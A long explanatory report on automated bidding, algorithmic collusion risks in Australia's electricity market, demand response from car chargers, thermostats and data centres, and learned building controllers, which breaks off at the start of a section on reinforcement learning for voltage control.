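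The market's rules put the remaining responsibility on the owner. An owner must rebid as soon as practicable after learning of a material change and give a specific, verifiable reason. Bids must not be false or misleading, and the plant must be able to carry them out. Every participant must have staff available at all times to respond to dispatch instructions. However, the AEMC's staff had heard that some companies with automated bidding had no trader on duty overnight, in breach of the rules. This anecdotal evidence doesn't show how common the practice is.

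The volume of bids makes close supervision difficult.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered generating units | 295 | 420 |
| Initial offers | 1.5 million | 6.5 million |
| Rebids | 5.4 million | 73 million |
| Battery rebids | 2.6 million | 49 million |
| Bids per unit | about 23,000 | about 189,000 |

The 2025 total averages more than two rebids a second. About 85 per cent of all bids that year were for frequency services. These counts do not separate learned software from simpler programs. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as an algorithm with pre-defined instructions that sets some part of a bid with little or no human intervention, so a program with one fixed rule would qualify. The regulator found that auto-bidding produces the "vast majority" of rebids from batteries and renewable plants.

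According to the bulletin, the risk is higher when automated bids go straight to AEMO and the owner cannot verify or adjust them. The market receives more than two rebids a second, so a person can hardly read every bid. Being able to verify and adjust bids probably means setting limits beforehand, watching for anomalies and being able to take over by hand. The regulator also reminds owners that they remain liable for bids made by outside software, and that the software's supplier may be liable too.

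The bulletin has no legal force. The AER planned to revise its binding guideline on rebidding but postponed the work because a related market reform was running late. For now, the regulator accepts automatic logs as records of a rebid if they capture the inputs, the decision logic and the output. Such logs can show that a price forecast changed, but they are less useful for showing whether the owner's strategy was to compete or to push prices up. The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocacy group, argues in its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) that there is currently no way to tell a legitimate reason for rebidding from a simple wish for more profit.

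### How competitors can keep prices high without an agreement

A bid that obeys every rule can still be part of a harmful pattern. Suppose four batteries can each deliver 100 MW in the evening, and their stored energy cost $60 per MWh. The market needs 300 MW, and the only other supplier is a gas plant offering at $300. If all four batteries offer all their capacity at $60, the price is $60 and no battery makes a profit. If each moves 40 MW into a price band above $300, the batteries supply only 240 MW and the gas plant sets the price at $300. Each battery then makes a profit of $240 per MWh on 60 MW, or $14,400 an hour.

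Any one of the four batteries could earn more by offering its full 100 MW while the others held back. The batteries would then supply 280 MW in total, the gas plant would still set the price, and that battery would earn $24,000. If a second battery did the same, the batteries would offer 320 MW and the price would fall to $60.

High prices last only if something discourages owners from doing this. The threat of a price war is enough here, because the extra $9,600 from doing so is less than the $14,400 lost in an hour at $60. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions, without any agreement. People can collude this way without software. The AEMC cites work by Byrne and de Roos on petrol stations in Perth, where BP led price rises, rivals learned to follow and profit margins rose by up to 57 per cent.

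The AEMC's staff consider the electricity market vulnerable because competitors meet 288 times a day, sell an identical product and can see a lot of information about each other. Commercial software can process AEMO's published data to let a company almost see how much its competitors are due to produce for the rest of the day. The ten largest companies generated nearly 80 per cent of the market's electricity in 2023.

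### Simulations of learning batteries

The idea that programs could reach such outcomes on their own owes much to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put reinforcement learning programs into a standard economic model of a few firms that set prices repeatedly. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others charged low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones.

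The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how valuable each action has been in each situation. After every action, the program updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the situation, a the action taken, r the profit that followed and s′ the new situation. The maximum is the highest value in the table for s′. The number α sets how much one experience counts, and γ how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random.

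Abada and Lambin, in *Algorithms in Power Markets*, applied Q-learning to batteries. They simulated a few companies that each managed a fleet of batteries for many households. Each company had its own program, which had to maximise the households' surplus. The program received only past market prices, so it had no data showing that competitors existed. The programs trained at the same time, quickly learned to use market power and systematically reached collusive outcomes.

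The two economists then added another player to maximise the benefit to society or minimise excess profits, but it made no significant difference. Prices became more competitive when each small battery owner had an independent program, and also when a market participant intervened while the programs were still learning.

In their published version, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) are more careful about the cause. They call the outcomes "seemingly collusive" and show that imperfect exploration, instead of sophisticated strategy, could produce them. In the four-battery example, a program learns early in training, when all four offer everything, that offering 100 MW earns nothing. Later the others hold back, and offering 100 MW would earn $24,000, but the program rarely tries it because its table still contains the old value of zero.

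With α at 0.1 and future profit ignored, one successful trial raises that value only to $2,400. It would take nine such trials to raise it above the $14,400 for holding back. If exploration stops before then, the high price remains even though no program has learned to punish anyone.

The two explanations imply different outcomes for more capable software. Programs that explore better might discover that undercutting pays, and so lower prices, or they might discover how to punish undercutting. In later slides for *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) list both punishment strategies and numerical biases among the explanations still under investigation.

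The products on sale also seem to work differently from these simulated programs. According to public descriptions, Autobidder and Mosaic forecast prices and then optimise bids, whereas a Q-learning program finds its bids by trial and error. An optimiser would hold back volume to raise the price only if it modelled its own effect on the price instead of taking the forecast as given. A large battery's effect may be big enough to be worth modelling. Software that did this would be exercising ordinary market power on its owner's behalf, which doesn't require learning to coordinate with anyone.

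### Objections, and the problem of a shared supplier

In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly, who works for the energy retailer Flow Power, raises several objections to the worry about collusion. Owners set their own constraints on the software, so identical programs may behave differently. Batteries also have different purposes. Some belong to companies with power stations and retail customers, some have long-term contracts, and others provide services to the network. A battery can profit by departing from the common strategy, and software suppliers have little to gain from illegal collusion.

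Owners' differing aims are a good reason to doubt that Abada and Lambin's result applies directly to Australia. Kelly's point about the profit from abandoning collusion is weaker, because this temptation exists in every cartel and the threat of a price war can outweigh it. The suppliers' intentions would matter little if the pattern arose unintentionally.

Kelly also argues, correctly, that bidding software strengthens competition by letting small companies run a battery without paying for a trading floor. He puts the average revenue of a large battery in this market at $150,000 per megawatt in 2024, or $15 million for a 100 MW battery, and a team of traders working around the clock would cost a sizeable share of that.

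The regulator worries about a simpler route to collusion, in which several owners use the same outside supplier and its software treats their combined capacity as a block. If one supplier ran all four batteries in the example to maximise their total profit, it would hold back volume just as a single owner of 400 MW would, without needing a price war or reinforcement learning. Abada and Lambin's finding that separate programs compete more is consistent with this. The regulator therefore expects suppliers to prepare each owner's bids independently, and warns that cartels and concerted practices can bring criminal or civil penalties.

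The law is less clear about separate programs that arrive at high prices without contact between their owners. Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, concluded that Australian law did not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. He proposed that companies notify the authorities of their algorithms, that the market publish less bidding information, and that the legal definition of a concerted practice cover autonomous collusion. The AEMC's staff agreed that the law was uncertain, but warned that companies might find it hard to judge which changes to an algorithm they had to report.

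### What the Australian market data show

The AER found no sign of sustained market power across the market in 2025, and several trends suggest that battery owners are competing harder. In the first quarter of 2024, 90 per cent of battery charging offers were at prices below zero, meaning that the owners wanted to be paid for taking electricity. By the first quarter of 2026 this had fallen to 68 per cent, and the share below −$100 had fallen from 80 to 46 per cent. Owners had therefore become willing to charge at higher prices, which would not be expected if they were colluding.

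Installed battery capacity rose from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW during 2025, and average wholesale prices fell in every region, according to the AER. In New South Wales they fell from about $150 to $119 per MWh. In the June quarter of 2026, the average price was 47 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to AEMO's *How Australia’s energy markets are evolving*.

Falling prices do not rule out collusion, because prices might have fallen further without it. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that when discharging batteries set the price in the June quarter of 2025, it averaged $478, almost double the figure a year before. Such high prices do not prove collusion, because batteries save their energy for the most expensive hours and would normally set a high average price even in a fiercely competitive market.

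The regulator compared seven batteries in New South Wales, two owned by companies with no other generation there and five by companies with larger portfolios of plants. When supply was tightest in 2025, the standalone batteries offered 60 per cent of their capacity below the market price, compared with 35 per cent for the batteries in portfolios. The sample is small, but the regulator saw a similar difference in Victoria. The difference was less evident in Queensland and South Australia.

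Ownership offers a simple explanation. If a company holds back some battery capacity and the price rises by $10 per megawatt-hour, its other 1,000 MW of running plant earns an extra $10,000 an hour. A company that owns only one battery has no other plant to gain from the higher price. The regulator thinks some portfolio owners may be exercising market power. That is more consistent with companies using software to pursue their own interests than with programs that have learned to cooperate with rivals.

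Evidence from petrol retailing gives more reason for concern. The AEMC cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where average margins rose by 9 per cent after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 29 per cent where only two stations competed in a postcode area. Electricity has some protections that petrol lacks. A generator that has already sold 80 MW of its 100 MW at a fixed price gains from a higher market price on only 20 MW. The AEMC's staff expect this protection to weaken over time, because persistently high market prices raise prices in the next round of contracts. A cap on market prices also limits the profit from collusion.

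Regulators may struggle to recognise algorithmic collusion if it arises. Examining a program's inputs does not reveal whether it can learn to collude. Another proposed test, retraining the program and watching what it does, would be expensive for its owner. The AEMC's staff think more competition is the most effective remedy, including more flexible demand and easier entry for new plants.

### When automated traders all react to one price

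Automated traders can also cause trouble by reacting together. Some European system operators publish a price for imbalances close to real time, and companies may respond to it on their own initiative. Suppose such a network is 300 MW short and the published price jumps. Ten automated traders, each with a 100 MW battery, respond at once, delivering 1,000 MW and turning the shortage into a 700 MW surplus. The price then collapses, all ten stop, and the shortage returns.

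Each program in this example responded reasonably to the information it had. None needs to use machine learning or have data about the others for the swing to occur. The size of the swing depends on how many programs respond, how quickly they respond and how old the published price is when they receive it. Random delays or gradual responses would reduce the swing, but traders earn more by acting first, so they have little reason to adopt either.

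Australia's dispatch process protects against this failure. If ten batteries offered 1,000 MW and AEMO needed 300 MW, its calculation would accept only 300 MW. The AEMC's staff consider this a safeguard for the power system, provided batteries and other devices follow their dispatch targets. The safeguard doesn't cover devices outside the process, such as home equipment that switches on or off at the same time.

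### RAND's model of AI users on a grid

In a game model from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. Their paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapts an existing model in which generators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators choose how much to take for their customers. One randomly chosen company at a time may revise its choice. The score for the whole grid is the customers' benefit minus the cost of generation, with a heavy penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

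Companies choose by a rule that favours good options but occasionally picks bad ones. The probability of choosing option a is

exp(T uₐ) / Σⱼ exp(T uⱼ)

where uₐ is the option's payoff to the company and the sum covers all its options. A larger T makes the best option more likely. In the main experiment, a company with AI can choose from every possible output or load, while a company without it can consider only options close to its present choice.

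The team varied the number of AI users from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each, running 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for every setting. With three AI users of each type, the grid reached its best score fairly quickly and mostly stayed there. With six or more of each, it got there faster, but a growing number of runs later dropped to a much worse state and tended to stay there.

The team also tested AI that let companies decide more often, lose their communications less often or choose the best option more reliably. None of these changes produced the same drop in efficiency. Efficiency fell only when many AI users had unrestricted options and could make mistakes.

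The choice rule explains much of this. Suppose that T times the payoff is 5 lower for every bad option than for the best one. The chance of choosing a bad option is then 2.6 per cent if there are four of them and 40 per cent if there are 100, even though the payoffs are the same. A wider choice also permits bigger mistakes, and companies confined to small changes can't easily compensate for them. When the team confined AI users to small changes as well, the runs became stable but scored worse than the best runs with few AI users.

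The model represents AI as a longer list of options with the same tendency to err, and nothing in it learns from data. A real battery program has a physical limit on its output, and an optimiser normally doesn't pick bad options at random, though a bad forecast can have a similar effect. The model also has no central calculation that could correct several companies at once. Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that an authority able to coordinate the companies might recover the lost efficiency. ERCOT's and AEMO's dispatch software does roughly this kind of coordination every five minutes.

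RAND released the study as a working paper without formal peer review. It tests a single algorithm, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model it built on. Its advice to restrict the options open to AI users, or to keep them under human oversight, is reasonable for equipment that responds to prices outside central dispatch. The study's model does not represent overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a drop in its score indicates wasted money or an imbalance between supply and demand, but is little evidence of the chance of a blackout.

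## Demand response through thermostats, car chargers and data centres

The dispatch calculation mostly excludes home car chargers, thermostats and heat pumps, so a system operator's software does not set each device's consumption. But a private company can switch hundreds of thousands of them at once. The industry calls such a group a virtual power plant, meaning many small devices controlled together as if they were a single power station. Virtual power plants usually provide demand response, which means changing electricity use, by price or by remote control, to help balance the grid.

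### How Octopus Energy charges a customer's car

Octopus Energy, Britain's largest household electricity supplier, has a tariff that lets it decide when customers' cars charge at home. According to Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go*, the customer connects a car or charger through a phone app, then sets how much charge the car needs and a time between 4 and 11 a.m. by which it must be ready. Octopus's software platform, Kraken, then chooses the charging periods and starts and stops the charging remotely, without anyone approving each period.

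The slides in Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus* (2024) divide the work into forecasting the inputs, setting the parameters, calculating the best schedule and carrying it out. The inputs include market prices, when drivers plug in and leave, how full their batteries are on arrival and how often they demand an immediate charge. Octopus says that machine learning finds the best charging time, but does not specify which step uses it. It is most likely used to forecast drivers' behaviour, because calculating the schedule is an ordinary optimisation problem, simpler than the one for a battery that trades. The schedule has to deliver the charge the driver asked for at the lowest forecast cost. A 7 kW charger delivers 3.5 kWh in half an hour, so a car that needs 21 kWh charges in the six cheapest half-hours before its deadline.

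If 10,000 such cars each scheduled their own charging from the same price forecast, they would all choose the same six half-hours and together draw 70 MW. Octopus instead schedules the fleet as a whole, using one price curve from its traders, and a second program divides that schedule among the cars. With a fleet limit of 40 MW, for example, delivering the same 210 MWh would take five and a quarter hours. According to the slides, the driver's deadline and charge level take priority over the price of energy.

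The system operator can also ask Octopus to increase charging when there is surplus renewable power, or to stop it at busy times. Octopus then decides which cars respond. Joining the tariff automatically enrols customers in this flexibility service and bars them from joining another.

A driver can override the schedule with a "boost" button, switch smart charging off in the app, or unplug the car. Boosting costs more. Octopus Energy advertises smart charging from 6.5 pence per kWh and lists an average standard rate of 26.32 pence for late 2026. At those rates, a 21 kWh charge costs £1.37 on Octopus's schedule and £5.53 on the driver's. In May 2026, Octopus Energy announced a limit of six hours of cheap charging a day, with an optional cap that stops charging before the higher rate begins.

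Control of these devices can be slow and poorly coordinated. Octopus checks on cars at intervals, so it can take up to 30 minutes to stop a newly plugged-in car from charging. If another company's app runs the home battery, its instructions could conflict with those for the car, and the two programs could undo each other's work even when both are working as intended. Britain has no central register of which company controls which device. Octopus estimates that Elexon, the body appointed to coordinate this market, is at least 18 months from doing so.

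### How much power the fleet represents

The tariff covered 150,000 cars in May 2024. Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go speeds past 1GW of shiftable energy* (2024) counted them as 1 GW of shiftable demand, or about 6.7 kW each. Octopus has 59 per cent of Britain's customers on electric car tariffs, more than half a million drivers, according to later research by the consultancy Cornwall Insight cited in Octopus Energy's *Half a million Brits ditch pump pain by charging their car*. That includes tariffs under which Octopus doesn't control the charging. If most of its car-tariff customers are still on the controlled tariff, as they were in 2025, the programme has at least a quarter of a million drivers.

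Kraken also manages home devices for other energy companies. It reported 2 GW from more than 500,000 devices in July 2025 (Kraken, 2025) and a total of 2.5 GW that December (Kraken, *No coal for Christmas!*, 2025). Both are the company's own figures and include heat pumps as well as cars.

These gigawatts are the most the devices could draw together, far more than they normally do. At 3.5 miles per kWh, the efficiency Octopus treats as typical, a car driven 20 miles a day needs 5.7 kWh. The 150,000 cars of 2024 would then need about 860 MWh a day, an average of 36 MW. Octopus can cut demand by 1 GW only when the cars charging are drawing at least that much. But it could add hundreds of megawatts within moments by starting every plugged-in car at once, which drivers acting independently would almost never do.

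### When half a million chargers switch together

If 500,000 chargers started at the same moment, each drawing 7 kW, demand would jump by 3.5 GW. In December 2022, PJM's 30-minute reserve was about 7 per cent of demand. At that ratio, a network with 35 GW of demand would have about 2.5 GW of reserve, about 1 GW less than the chargers would need.

The speed of the jump is a bigger problem than its size. An extra 10 per cent of demand affects frequency much as losing 10 per cent of supply would. On a 50 Hz network with an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds, frequency would start falling at 50 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.5 Hz per second. Relays could begin disconnecting customers within seconds, long before 30-minute reserve could help.

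Ordinary timers can cause such a jump. On Octopus's simpler tariff, customers set the timer themselves and cheap power starts at 00:30, so every charger set to start then adds to the jump. A fleet scheduler working in half-hour blocks could cause a similar jump on the hour or half-hour. An intruder who hijacked the chargers could also cause one.

The remedy is to make each charger wait a random time before it changes its power. If N chargers, each drawing power P, have delays spread evenly between zero and D seconds, demand rises at an average rate of N × P / D.

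| Maximum delay | Average rise per second | Average rise per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 MW at once | 3,500 MW at once |
| 10 minutes | 5.8 MW | 350 MW |
| 30 minutes | 1.9 MW | 117 MW |

With a maximum random delay of ten minutes, an average of about 833 chargers start each second. The standard deviation is only about 29, so demand rises almost linearly. Automatic generation control can follow such a ramp, and at least one five-minute dispatch run can schedule more generation before it ends. After ten minutes, however, demand is still 3.5 GW higher, and a network without enough capacity still cannot meet it.

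The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers within their scope in Britain to apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds whenever charging would start or change its rate. This maximum must be remotely adjustable, up to 1,800 seconds. The owner can cancel each delay, and the delay does not apply if other equipment has already imposed an equivalent one.

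The rules also define "default charging hours", when a charger runs no matter when the car was plugged in. The UK Government counts 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays as peak hours. If many owners set their chargers to start when the evening peak ends, the delay spreads the starts over the next ten minutes.

The delay does not apply while a charger provides what the regulations call "response DSR services" (DSR stands for demand-side response), presumably because a charger can't help in an emergency if it first has to wait ten minutes. As a result, the fastest programmes, whose software adjusts many devices at once, operate without this safeguard and depend on limits the company sets itself.

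### Thermostats and the rebound after an event

Thermostat programmes store energy in the building itself. On a hot afternoon a utility might raise the temperature setting in each participating home by 2 degrees for three hours, while customers who become uncomfortable can change it back. A simple model of the indoor temperature T is

C × dT/dt = (Tₒ − T)/R − q

where Tₒ is the outdoor temperature, R measures how well the house resists heat, C is the heat it absorbs per degree and q is the rate at which the air conditioner removes heat. A learned model could estimate R and C for each home from its past temperatures.

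For example, a house with a thermal resistance (R) of 2°C per kilowatt and a heat capacity (C) of 2.5 kWh per °C is kept at 24°C on a 34°C day. Its air conditioner must remove 5 kW of heat, which takes 2 kW of electricity if it removes 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. When the setting rises to 26°C, the air conditioner switches off until the house has warmed by 2°C, then runs slightly less than before. When the setting returns to 24°C after the event, it must also remove the heat stored while the house warmed. If that takes an hour, 100,000 such homes would behave as follows.

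| Period | Power per home | Change for 100,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 2.0 kW | None |
| First 67 minutes | 0 kW | −200 MW |
| Rest of the three hours | 1.6 kW | −40 MW |
| Hour after the event | 3.8 kW | +180 MW |

A utility that reported only the first hour would greatly overstate what its programme can sustain. Each home saves 3 kWh during the event but only about 1.2 kWh over the whole period. The rebound could create a new peak just as people come home and start cooking. Restoring the settings gradually over three hours would reduce the extra demand to about 47 MW.

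A home that opts out late adds more to demand than it would have saved by staying in the programme. In the third hour, a home that stays in saves 0.4 kW, while one whose thermostat has just been returned to 24°C draws 1.8 kW more than normal. If about 18 per cent of the homes opted out together at that point, they would cancel the whole reduction for the next hour. Forecasting opt-outs therefore matters as much as forecasting temperature. Opt-out forecasts are least reliable on exceptionally hot days, when discomfort is greatest and past data are scarce.

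Low participation also limits demand response. Nick Chaset, who runs Octopus's US business and the software company Uplight, said in Volts' *Can distributed energy work around American utilities?* that a "great" American utility programme reaches 5 to 20 per cent of customers, against 60 per cent at Octopus. Where a programme falls in that range depends partly on whether customers sign up themselves or the utility enrols their devices automatically. Chaset sells these services, so he is not a neutral source, but the comparison is consistent with Octopus's practice of offering a cheap tariff on the condition that it can control customers' devices.

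Prices and requests can move demand without remote control. Octopus's 2024 slides report that customers on its heat pump tariff moved 45 per cent of their demand into the intended periods. In its Saving Sessions, the company asks customers to use less electricity at certain times and pays those who do. More than a million customers shifted over 2 GWh in the winter of 2023–24, or less than 2 kWh each. Octopus Energy's *1.8 million Octopus smart customers step in to help balance the grid* (2026) reports eight such sessions in the summer of 2025 and six more since April 2026.

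### Google's learned cooling controller

A controller in a large building can adjust more than a thermostat setting. A chiller plant has compressors, pumps and cooling towers, and saving energy in one can mean using more in another. In an early documented case, a learned model ran such equipment in closed loop at Google's data centres.

When the system was introduced in 2016, it recommended settings and data centre staff decided whether to apply them. This saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that this took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the same savings were possible without applying the settings by hand. By 2018 the software was applying them itself.

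*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software chooses the combination that is predicted to use the least energy within safety constraints and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against its own constraints before acting on it.

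Google built eight safety mechanisms into the software. The software discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently and checks the rest against limits written by data centre staff. It continuously monitors the plant and communicates with it. If the plant violates a constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state to avoid a sudden change. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and staff can take over at any time. Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings.

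Google reported that its cooling savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. These figures compare the plant with its past performance, so differences in weather and equipment could account for some of the improvement. They also cover only cooling, so if cooling takes a tenth of a site's power, a 30 per cent saving lowers the total by 3 per cent.

The controller surprised staff by using winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. It was still doing its assigned job within limits that people had set, which is far from emergent agency.

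It is less clear whether the controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case because it could have been predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane call their core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. This is decent evidence that the controller used reinforcement learning, but their algorithm also predicts the results of candidate actions, so the two labels overlap.

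### Better tests in two other buildings

Luo and colleagues controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes their software considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the energy use of each and whether it would break a limit, and the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. The software rejected an action if

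μ꜀ + α σ꜀ > u

where μ꜀ is the average prediction for a limited quantity such as water temperature, σ꜀ is the spread, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. Among the actions left, it normally chose the one with the lowest μₑ + α σₑ, the same sum for energy.

With α at 1, for example, an action predicted to use 400 kW with a spread of 10 scores 410, and one predicted to use 390 kW with a spread of 30 scores 420. The software chooses the first because its score is lower. Occasionally it explores by subtracting the spread instead, so the scores become 390 and 360 and it chooses the second. It therefore ran small experiments on a live plant, but only with actions that met the limits.

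The trial was better designed than Google's comparison. The learned controller and Trane's conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The team excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the improvement over an ordinary plant might be larger.

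It was hard to make the limits complete because facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write down every rule. They and the team arrived at 59 constraints on actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and some combinations left no permitted action. Predictions could not guarantee that readings would stay within their limits, and both controllers sometimes broke those limits, at comparable rates.

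The old data also caused trouble because the conventional rules had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on it learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from conditions alone. Such a model can look accurate on past data but be useless for choosing an action, so the team had to test separately whether its predictions changed sensibly when a setting changed.

The controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather at high loads, the equipment was already near its maximum, which left less to optimise. A grid operator most needs savings on the afternoon when the grid is under most strain, but a 9 per cent saving over the season could be much smaller then.

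### Cutting a data centre's power on request

A data centre can also reduce the computing itself. Training an AI model can take days or weeks, and slowing the work for three hours usually does no harm. Software from Emerald AI uses this flexibility. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the software on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona.

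Users place each job in one of four classes. Flex 0 jobs must not be slowed. The other classes allow average speed over three to six hours to fall by up to 10 per cent for Flex 1, 25 per cent for Flex 2 and 50 per cent for Flex 3. A model trained on the jobs' past behaviour predicts how much power each job would save and how much it would slow down. The software then limits the power of the chips, pauses jobs or gives them fewer chips. One version concentrates the cuts on the most flexible jobs, and another spreads the slowdown across jobs in proportion to what each allows.

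Local utilities set the test requirements. On 1 and 3 May 2025, during peak demand on their networks, the cluster had to cut its power by 25 per cent for three hours. It had 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up, and had to stay below its original level afterwards to avoid a "snap back", the computing equivalent of a thermostat rebound. It met both targets. In a third test, based on a 2020 emergency in California, it cut power by 15 per cent and then by another 10 per cent.

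A data centre's mix of work determines how hard it is to cut power. In one test mix, 14 of the 32 groups of eight chips ran jobs that couldn't be slowed. If all groups drew equal power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44 per cent to reduce the total by a quarter. A data centre devoted to answering users' questions in real time could cut much less.

The team reports no missed targets in 33 experiments with 212 jobs. However, most of its members worked for Emerald AI, and the team chose the mixes of jobs with industry partners and measured the jobs in advance. The trial was also tiny by grid standards. At a typical maximum of 400 watts per chip, the chips could draw about 102 kW, so the cut was at most 26 kW, roughly the power of four home car chargers.

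*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), again written mostly by people from Emerald AI, describes a later trial in London that removed some of these advantages. The software did not have the job schedule, and some requests came without warning.

| | Phoenix, 2025 | London |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 GPUs | 96 newer GPUs, 130 kW |
| Requests | Peak periods identified ahead | 22 events from the network company National Grid and the research institute EPRI |
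| Main reduction | 25% for three hours | 10–40% for two to ten hours |
| Fastest reported cut | 15-minute ramp | About 30% within 40 seconds |
| Reported result | No missed targets | All of more than 200 targets met |

A response within forty seconds can help a grid recover after losing a power station, but it is too slow to stop the initial fall in frequency, which can reach a dangerous level within ten seconds. The perfect record is encouraging, but even 200 independent successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. The targets within one event were not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

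In a US test from the same work, software moved 10 per cent of live requests to an AI model from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. Even jobs that must not slow down can be moved this way, because they keep running elsewhere. The move relieves the lines in Virginia but adds demand in Illinois, so someone has to check that Illinois has power to spare.

Larger commitments have followed, including 1 GW of demand response that Google has signed for its data centres, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Only metered reductions during real shortages will show how much of that a system operator can rely on. Planned, gradual cuts also differ from data centres disconnecting themselves during a fault.

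Colangelo and colleagues at Emerald AI cite studies suggesting that the United States could connect up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive new power stations or lines if the centres cut their power use by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. They describe 200 hours as "far less than 1% of the time", but it is 2.3 per cent of a year. The cuts would still reduce the centres' annual energy use by only about 0.6 per cent, though they would have to come in the hours when the grid needs them.

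### RAND's cold week in Europe

The evidence for the effect on a whole grid comes from models. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) used the power system model PyPSA to study several uses of AI. RAND, which published the study, says the team simulated a bitterly cold week in Europe, when the grid struggled to keep homes warm.

In the model, software that ran heating and cooling more efficiently in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Shifting demand to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, though the team warned that its method might have missed such benefits. Combining several uses did not always improve the result.

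A small cut in demand can double a grid's reserves, because reserve is the small difference between capacity and demand. A grid with 100 GW of capacity and 95 GW of demand has 5 GW to spare, and reducing demand by about 5 per cent doubles that. The modelled reduction depends on an assumption about how well the software works in extreme weather. The chiller trials give some reason for caution, since their savings shrank when the equipment was working hardest. Heating in a cold spell may behave differently, but it needs testing before anyone relies on the modelled figure.

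Load shifting also requires hours when the grid is less strained, and PJM had none overnight during the December 2022 storm. Delaying car charging through the evening would have added to the overnight load, because owners still needed their cars charged by morning.

RAND worries that software might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's performance. Even a simple optimiser can do this. If it has to cut 6 kW of electric heating while disturbing as few households as possible, it will choose one old house using 6 kW over three new ones using 2 kW each. If all the houses store the same amount of heat per degree, the old house also cools three times as fast as a new one would. The remedy is to add a fairness constraint, such as a minimum indoor temperature or a limit on how often the software may pick the same home. Somebody has to anticipate the need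 for such a constraint, as the facility managers found with their 83 constraints.

The other concern is that the software could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data barely cover. If a region had to evacuate at short notice, cars that Octopus expected to leave at 8 a.m. would have to leave at midnight, some of them still waiting for a cheap half-hour to charge. The boost button would help only drivers who noticed in time, and if they all pressed it at once, they would create the surge in demand that the schedule was meant to prevent. RAND recommends active human oversight and regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test such software before connecting it to the grid. A useful test would include a mass override as well as ordinary evenings, when these programmes already perform well.

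## Reinforcement learning for voltage control and power rerouting

Researchers have tried using reinforcement learning on transmission networks to keep voltages within limits and to reroute power away from overloaded lines, which control room staff still do largely by hand. A mistake in either job could affect a whole city, whereas Google's cooling controller acted on one building at a time. Almost all the published results come from simulators.

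### How operators control voltage

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a network, but voltage varies. Engineers track voltage at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. They express it in per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value. On a 220 kV network, 1.05 per unit is 231 kV. High voltage can damage equipment, and very low voltage can lead to a collapse of supply.

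Grid operators control voltage mainly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle without delivering net energy. Injecting it at a bus raises the voltage there and nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators can do either, capacitors inject it, and reactors absorb it. Transformers with tap changers can also adjust voltage by changing their winding ratio.

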